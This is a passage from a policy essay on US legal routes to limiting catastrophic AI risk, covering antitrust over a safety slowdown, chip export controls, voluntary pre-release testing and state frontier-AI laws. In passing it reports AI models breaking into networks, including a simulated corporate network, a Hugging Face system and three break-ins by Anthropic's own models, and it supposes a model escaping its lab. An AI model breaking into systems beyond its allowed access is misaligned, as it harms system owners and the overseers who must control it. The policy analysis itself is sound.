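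Consumer law has the least effect on dangers inside a laboratory. If a company trained a model that could design a pandemic virus, but sold nothing and made no public statement about safety, it would have no customers to deceive, and the FTC would struggle to show that it was likely to injure consumers. Such a company is plausible, since the founders of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, announced in 2024 that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligent AI. If the model escaped and damaged other companies' computers, the FTC might argue that the company had injured the people whose data was on them, but only after the harm had happened. Penalising broken promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones, unless another law requires specific promises.

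Some policy analysts would still rather rely on existing law. In *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, Rinehart (2025) applies the financial concept of a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. Legislators who wait can still regulate once they know more, while those who act early may lock in a mistake. He was criticising broad state AI bills, partly about algorithmic discrimination, and his argument is strong for that problem. But waiting is valuable only if legislators can still act once they learn that regulation is needed. If the first serious accident could kill a great many people, waiting until it happens means losing the chance to prevent it.

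### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Competition law can discourage developers from cooperating on safety. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone who loses money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

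Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes subscriptions worth less. As evidence that the coordination began earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask the government for rules, but they object to rivals agreeing to slow down together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

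The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, since companies may behave alike without one. Four executives praising an idea in public on the same day is weak evidence that they agreed on a pace.

If the companies did sign a binding agreement to slow down, safety would probably be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. If 30 million Americans paid $20 a month and a slowdown made the service worth 5 per cent less, they would lose $30 million a month,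 which the court would triple to $90 million in damages. The risk of such damages is a strong reason for a company's lawyers to keep its executives out of talks about slowing down, even if this suit fails.

Amodei had expected the antitrust problem. He wrote in his essay that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Altman's view is reasonable for companies that compare testing methods or warn one another about a dangerous flaw. They run little legal risk, because sharing that information does not stop them competing.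 Amodei's view is reasonable for an agreement on when to train the next model, which limits what the companies offer customers. Competition law treats such limits much more harshly.

Companies could use a loosely worded formal exemption to cooperate on prices as well as safety. Regulators could instead publish guidance, which would help with information sharing. But private plaintiffs can still sue even when the Justice Department or the FTC tells companies that it does not plan to challenge an arrangement, so guidance would not have prevented the subscribers' case.

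A legal route to a narrow antitrust waiver already exists. According to LawAI, section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits over actions they take under those agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let rival suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. LawAI thought it could cover an agreement to pause, or to set a pace for ever larger training runs. Such an agreement would need the approval of President Trump, who has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

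## Export rules on chips and models

An agreement among American companies to slow down would leave their Chinese rivals free to carry on. Since 2022 the US government has tried to slow those rivals by requiring a licence to send China the chips used to train frontier models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, decides who gets a licence. In a January 2025 rule, BIS (2025) gave a reason close to catastrophic risk, arguing that frontier models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and that developers need advanced chips to build such models.

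BIS restricted chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, without Congress having to pass a law about AI chips. The Act continues a system of controls from the Cold War and covers almost any technology that officials consider important to national security.

### How a chip gets its score

The BIS control list covers more than 3,000 items, according to LawAI. An exporter applies for a licence by naming the product, the buyer and the intended use. Officials review some sales under a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban, and others case by case. The rules also cover foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Without that provision, the rules would miss most AI chips, because Nvidia, the Californian company that designs the leading ones, has them made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

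The main test for an AI chip is its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × L

where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 reflects the fact that each step contains two operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, performs about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast and the score comes out the same, so a company cannot lower the score by quoting a different precision.

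A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A weaker chip can also need one if its performance density, meaning its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is high, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips into a strong system. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fit just under these limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, and a second threshold begins at 2,400. Its performance density is 2.9, and a chip with that TPP would need a licence at 3.2.

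### Four years of changes

The first rule, issued in October 2022, also had a gap, because it covered only chips that could exchange data with one another at high speed. Nvidia slowed that connection on the H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later BIS (2023) removed the connection test, which stopped sales of the H800 there, and Nvidia brought out the H20. According to *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the models that startled American officials in early 2025 largely on H800s and H20s.

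In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to control the models as well. Its AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and introduced the first controls on the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS left out open-weight models because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. It also left out any closed model weaker than the best open one, since controlling a weaker model would achieve nothing. The rule would therefore have covered the weights of fewer models as open ones improved.

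The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS never enforced it. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and allied governments (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS formally deleted the entry for model weights in November 2026. An American developer can now generally send a closed model's weights abroad without a licence, but not to blacklisted organisations or to anyone it knows will use them to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Those restrictions depend on the recipient and its plans, so a model that could help to design a virus faces no extra restrictions.

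Chip policy meanwhile tightened, then loosened. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. By August they were willing to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS (2026) moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

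Nvidia had to route its H200 chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Constitution bars taxes on exports, which probably explains the route. A tariff does not make a chip less dangerous in the wrong hands, so the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the reason BIS gave for the controls.

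*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that by July 2026 more Chinese buyers had licences but few chips had arrived. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It has since stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). If all of those sales were H200s at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 of them. At full theoretical speed, which real training never reaches, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

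The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Congress largely shielded export licensing from court challenges, so officials can tighten the rules quickly when the technology changes and relax them just as quickly.

### Rented chips and the defence bill

Until November 2026, the controls covered where a chip went and who owned it, but a Chinese company in Shanghai could rent time on chips in Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that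 online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. Even at full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so a Chinese company cannot train a frontier model within the limit. It could still run a finished model, perhaps by renting from several unconnected data centres. The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. Four months earlier, BIS (2026) had given the government of the United Arab Emirates, and companies it approves there, access to advanced chips without a licence.

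Congress may soon write some of these choices into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). House and Senate leaders agreed to include them, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Neither chamber had yet voted on the combined bill.

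| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips as strong as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced chips |

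A Blackwell chip scores about 36,000, more than twice as much as an H200. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. None of the three measures would impose a safety duty on AI developers.

### Whether the controls have worked

Smuggling weakens the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia and the Justice Department are both investigating Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, and that Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate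 hearing*, 2026).

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on press reports, online adverts and court cases. If the middle estimate is right, the H200s licensed in a single quarter of 2026 may have equalled more than six months of smuggling at the 2024 rate. Companies have also evaded the controls by ordering parts. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, from TSMC.

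Even so, China appears to have much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that American sites held about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked and Chinese sites about 15 per cent. Epoch had data on only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide theirs, so the true gap could be smaller. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Huang has long argued that giving up the Chinese market hurts the United States, in part because it drives China to build its own chips. McGuire's figures suggest that this will take many years.

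The gap between the two countries' models is much narrower. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Nobody can observe how far they would have trailed without the controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money, which is good evidence that the controls slowed at least one strong competitor. But chip controls do little to stop developers from training on the answers of a rival's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

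### What a slower rival does for safety

The main argument that chip controls protect against catastrophe is that they give American developers more time. If Chinese developers are further behind, American developers can test a model for longer without losing their lead, and fewer companies in the world can build the most dangerous systems. Both benefits are real, but the first depends on American companies choosing to use the extra time for testing, which export law does not require. OpenAI needed no export licence to train the two models that broke into AISI's simulated company network, and a developer in California may buy as many chips as it can afford, whatever its safety record.

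The controls also do less than they could to keep weights out of the wrong hands. A licence requirement can stop a company from selling or sharing a dangerous model abroad, and it lets prosecutors bring a serious charge against an employee who passes one to a foreign government. It cannot stop a foreign hacker from stealing one. That takes better security at the developer, which an export rule can require only as a condition of a licence. Few developers need a licence now that BIS has deleted its entry for weights.

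Export regulations generally don't cover software that anyone may freely obtain, as LawAI points out, so an American developer can publish a model's weights worldwide without asking BIS. (Encryption programmers won something similar in 2000, after years of litigation.) The rules have even less reach over foreign models. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. Americans can download them because export law restricts only what leaves the country, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. Tighter chip controls might delay Moonshot's next model, but they cannot withdraw weights that are already public.

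Export controls can add only limited safety because Chinese models are months behind American ones and their weights are often published. If a closed American model gains a dangerous capability, a downloadable Chinese model will probably have it within a year or so. The delay is still useful if defenders use it, for example, to fix the software flaws that the new models can find.

### Chips in return for oversight

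A more ambitious idea is to let people buy large numbers of advanced chips only if somebody oversees what they build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a detailed version. At home, a company would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, meet security standards, allow audits of its data centres and share safety test results. Regulators might later require their approval before a run or a release. A company that refused these conditions could not accumulate the chips for frontier training.

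Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its oversight system. The plan copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons accept inspections and gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

The concentrated supply chain makes it more practical to control AI chips. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors could also check chips remotely. One proposal is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, and the inspector learns nothing else about the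 owner's work.

Existing law could support only the foreign half. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and the abandoned 2025 rule would have made approved foreign data centres meet baseline security standards. A condition on model testing would extend that approach. Export law does not apply to a sale from Nvidia to an American developer. LawAI considered whether the president could use the Defense Production Act to allocate chips only to companies that met safety requirements, but thought this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of a power that no administration had exercised since the Cold War. The domestic half would almost certainly need a new statute. Without one, Washington would be asking foreign governments to accept oversight that it does not impose on American companies, which build the most capable models.

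Belfield also concedes that the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, and a buyer could assemble the chips without attracting attention. Regulators could keep watching the largest training runs, where new abilities tend to appear first, but would gradually lose the ability to track companies that reproduce those abilities later.

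Chips already sold are another problem, since nobody can attach a condition to them now. Belfield would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identity, followed by random audits. The Chip Security Act would move in that direction. Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its processors for American audits. A registry would help find smuggled chips but would not cover chips that Huawei makes.

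The hardest part may be persuading China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States. Chinese leaders would have to accept inspections in exchange for chips that they have sometimes told their companies not to buy. American governments would have to offer those chips only in exchange for safety commitments. Since 2025 the Trump administration has granted access in return for a share of the revenue, and it changed the terms after a summit. A foreign government therefore has little reason to believe that accepting oversight would secure a steady supply.

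## Testing models before release without a statute

American officials have also wanted to know what American frontier models can do before release, but no statute requires developers to show them. President Biden used a Korean War-era law to make developers report their test results. President Trump revoked that requirement and later asked companies to share their models voluntarily.

### The 2023 reporting rule

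In his October 2023 executive order on AI, which also led to the DNA-screening framework, Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, at about a fifth of that, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

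A company had to describe its training plans, its security against theft and who held the model's weights. It also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The Commerce Department had begun demanding reports by 29 January 2024, according to LawAI. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making them quarterly, but it never finished the regulation. The reports would have given officials early warning of a dangerous model, but no access to the model or power to delay its release.

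Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to let presidents steer industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. Officials have mostly used this power to survey industries that matter to defence. BIS had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994.

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether Biden's order was legal. Some argued that the Act exists to increase production, not to restrict it, and others that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considered both arguments dubious, partly because Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defence. The argument about production also fits poorly with a rule that only required information.

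A better objection was that the rule was new. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment, while Biden wanted reports to continue indefinitely, in peacetime. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had said that even peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark does not bind a court, but it shows how far Biden had moved from earlier practice. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question.

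### Testing by agreement

The government still had voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, a new part of NIST, test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and told it to focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. By the spring of 2026 the leading companies were letting CAISI test their models, as *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes.

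That spring, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected private organisations and, after negotiations, to the federal government. AISI found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. White House officials then considered a review system that would let the government examine such models first.

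In late May, Trump abruptly postponed signing an AI executive order after the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

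*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to build a classified set of tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its new model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can then use the model to find and fix flaws in their systems before criminals have the model.

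Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports mostly describe this as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered the government two days would still be taking part.

The new test could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, even if its training used fewer than the 10^26 operations needed to fall under Biden's rule. But under Biden's rule officials could have learned of a large training run before it produced a model, while under Trump's order they learn what a model can do only after its developer brings it to them.

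### What the framework covers

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline but did not publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a meeting about the framework on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

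Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the White House framework for testing AI models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

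The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not explain why the government also withheld the unclassified part. Without that material, outsiders cannot tell what participating companies agree to or what officials do after a model performs alarmingly well.

Companies were cooperating before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

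The framework measures only hacking ability, so government testing of whether models can help with biological weapons still depends on CAISI's separate agreements. A review shortly before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic later confirmed three break-ins by its own models.

After those incidents the White House asked for more than early access. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that on 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed voluntary safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign.

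Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force began work in October and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the six signers. By the end of the month each company is to set up an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model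 safety'*).

Companies may feel pressure to agree to voluntary testing, even without an explicit threat, because two of the task force's vice chairs have powers that could be used against them. Emil Michael wrote the Pentagon memo calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Andrew Ferguson leads the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether a president could make testing compulsory

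A president who wanted to require tests could turn to three old laws, of which the Defense Production Act is the most promising. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts needed for national defence and put them ahead of other work. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators on a fixed schedule. LawAI points out that, under federal guidance, the same powers can be used to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. A dangerous model might contribute to any of these, so a president could argue that a contract to test one deserves priority.

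Ball and Frazier doubt that this would work. The Act is meant to get companies to produce what the country needs in an emergency, and they see no clear basis in it for inspecting a model that has little to do with a particular defence project. Section 705 lets officials inspect a company's books, records and property. But Ball and Frazier consider it a minor, supporting part of the Act, and think forcing a company to disclose a model does not fit neatly under any of its provisions.

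LawAI and Ball and Frazier disagree less than they appear to, because LawAI was defending a duty to report and Ball and Frazier were considering a duty to hand over a model. A duty to report has a fair chance in court, since a test result is ordinary business information. A duty to hand over a model would be harder to defend, especially since *Loper Bright*, and blocking a release would be harder still. LawAI suggested that the president could in theory order a careless developer to put other work ahead of its dangerous models, but thought this as unlikely as using the Act to ration chips.

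The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. They were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. On 8 October, the Department of Energy announced new spending under the Act in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), which suggests that at least its funding powers survived. A testing rule based on section 705 would lose its legal basis whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline.

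The second law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, on which the Justice Department based its rule on genomic data. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He can then regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. In the 2023 order, Biden used IEEPA to have American cloud companies identify foreign customers who might be training powerful models.

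LawAI suggested a stronger use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The leading developers sell worldwide, so the requirement would cover most of them. But IEEPA exempts "information" and "informational materials", and courts have not settled whether model weights count. The requirement would also be hard to apply to a model that an American company sold only to Americans.

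The Supreme Court has since read IEEPA narrowly in another dispute. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the law does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on its grant of power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that when Congress grants the power to tax, it does so explicitly, and that no president had found that power in IEEPA in almost fifty years.

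That ruling would not directly prevent compulsory testing, because a test is not a tax. The Court accepted that IEEPA gives presidents other ways to control Americans engaged in foreign commerce. But Roberts and two other justices also applied the principle from *West Virginia v. EPA* that Congress must clearly authorise a power of great economic and political significance, and they rejected any exception for emergency laws. The three other justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough, so this part of the opinion does not bind lower courts. A president who used a sanctions law to review American software would still have to explain why no earlier president had done so.

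The third law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets a president in a war or national emergency close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves. Congress added much of the wording in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers would navigate by American radio signals. The definition of these devices covers equipment that could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles, and LawAI thinks it could arguably include most of the computers used for AI. No president has used the power, and it is badly suited to testing because it might let officials shut down a data centre but does not make a developer show them a model. Ball and Frazier dismiss applying this law or IEEPA to AI as a stretched interpretation that courts would probably reject.

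### When a company declines

Ball and Frazier argue that the government doesn't need to compel testing, because a developer that skipped federal tests would be blamed if criminals then used its model. Developers also hope that cooperating will spare them a compulsory system. Meanwhile, the government gets to see the models without years of litigation. The argument is strong when applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have reputations to protect and hope to sell to the government. It is weaker for a company that is behind its rivals and would fall further behind by waiting a month. It does not apply to Moonshot, which can publish a model's weights from China without involving the U.S. government.

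Early access also gives officials no power to act on what they find, beyond warning infrastructure operators and pressing the developer to wait. The June order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. When the government wanted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June, it subjected them to export controls until the company had strengthened their security, according to Forlini. The controls worked like a general ban, probably because a company with customers worldwide cannot easily separate foreigners from Americans. They would not have stopped a developer from publishing its weights.

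Some members of Congress want a law that would let officials block a dangerous model. Currently, a developer that refuses to take part in pre-release testing can release its model without telling the government, and officials could then test it only once everyone else, including criminals, also had access.

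## Dedicated frontier laws

Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws apply even to a developer that sells nothing to the government, exports nothing and has not yet hurt anyone. They do not require a licence to train a model or official approval to release one.

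### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Written by state senator Scott Wiener, it covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from attacks on infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely, undergo an outside audit every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

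OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a risky setting. His point about smaller models is fair, but it is a reason to cover more of them. His point about risky uses is weaker, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know what every customer will do with it.

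A year later Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (law firm Goodwin, 2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement or compulsory audit. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. It still made California the first American state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted when the bill passed.

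### What the state laws require

The three state laws share most of their wording. They are California's SB 53 (copied in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

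A large developer's framework must describe how it tests models for dangerous abilities, decides whether to release them and protects their weights from theft. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also regularly send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. This duty covers internal use, which adjacent rules mostly miss because consumer law has little power over a model that a company never sells.

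Under SB 53, each developer decides what goes into its framework. The law sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until it changes the framework, failing to follow it is itself a violation.

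| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, as a presumption |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
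| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the code calls for outside evaluators |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

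New York's law was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the Act close to California's law. The final version has no outside audits or whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than those first proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. But New York added a regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules and require further safety disclosures without going back to the legislature.

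New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mostly lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The requirement is weaker than a licence because neither law lets officials reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

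California and Illinois protect employees who work on catastrophic AI risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation. In California, once an employee shows that retaliation contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent reasons to dismiss her. Engineers who do not work on safety have to rely on older whistleblower laws.

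The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in early 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about 38 minutes' worth. A European fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $420 million. Several violations could each bring a separate fine, and a company might lose customers after a published finding that it broke its own safety plan. But a company months behind its rivals could reasonably decide that catching up is worth $1 million.

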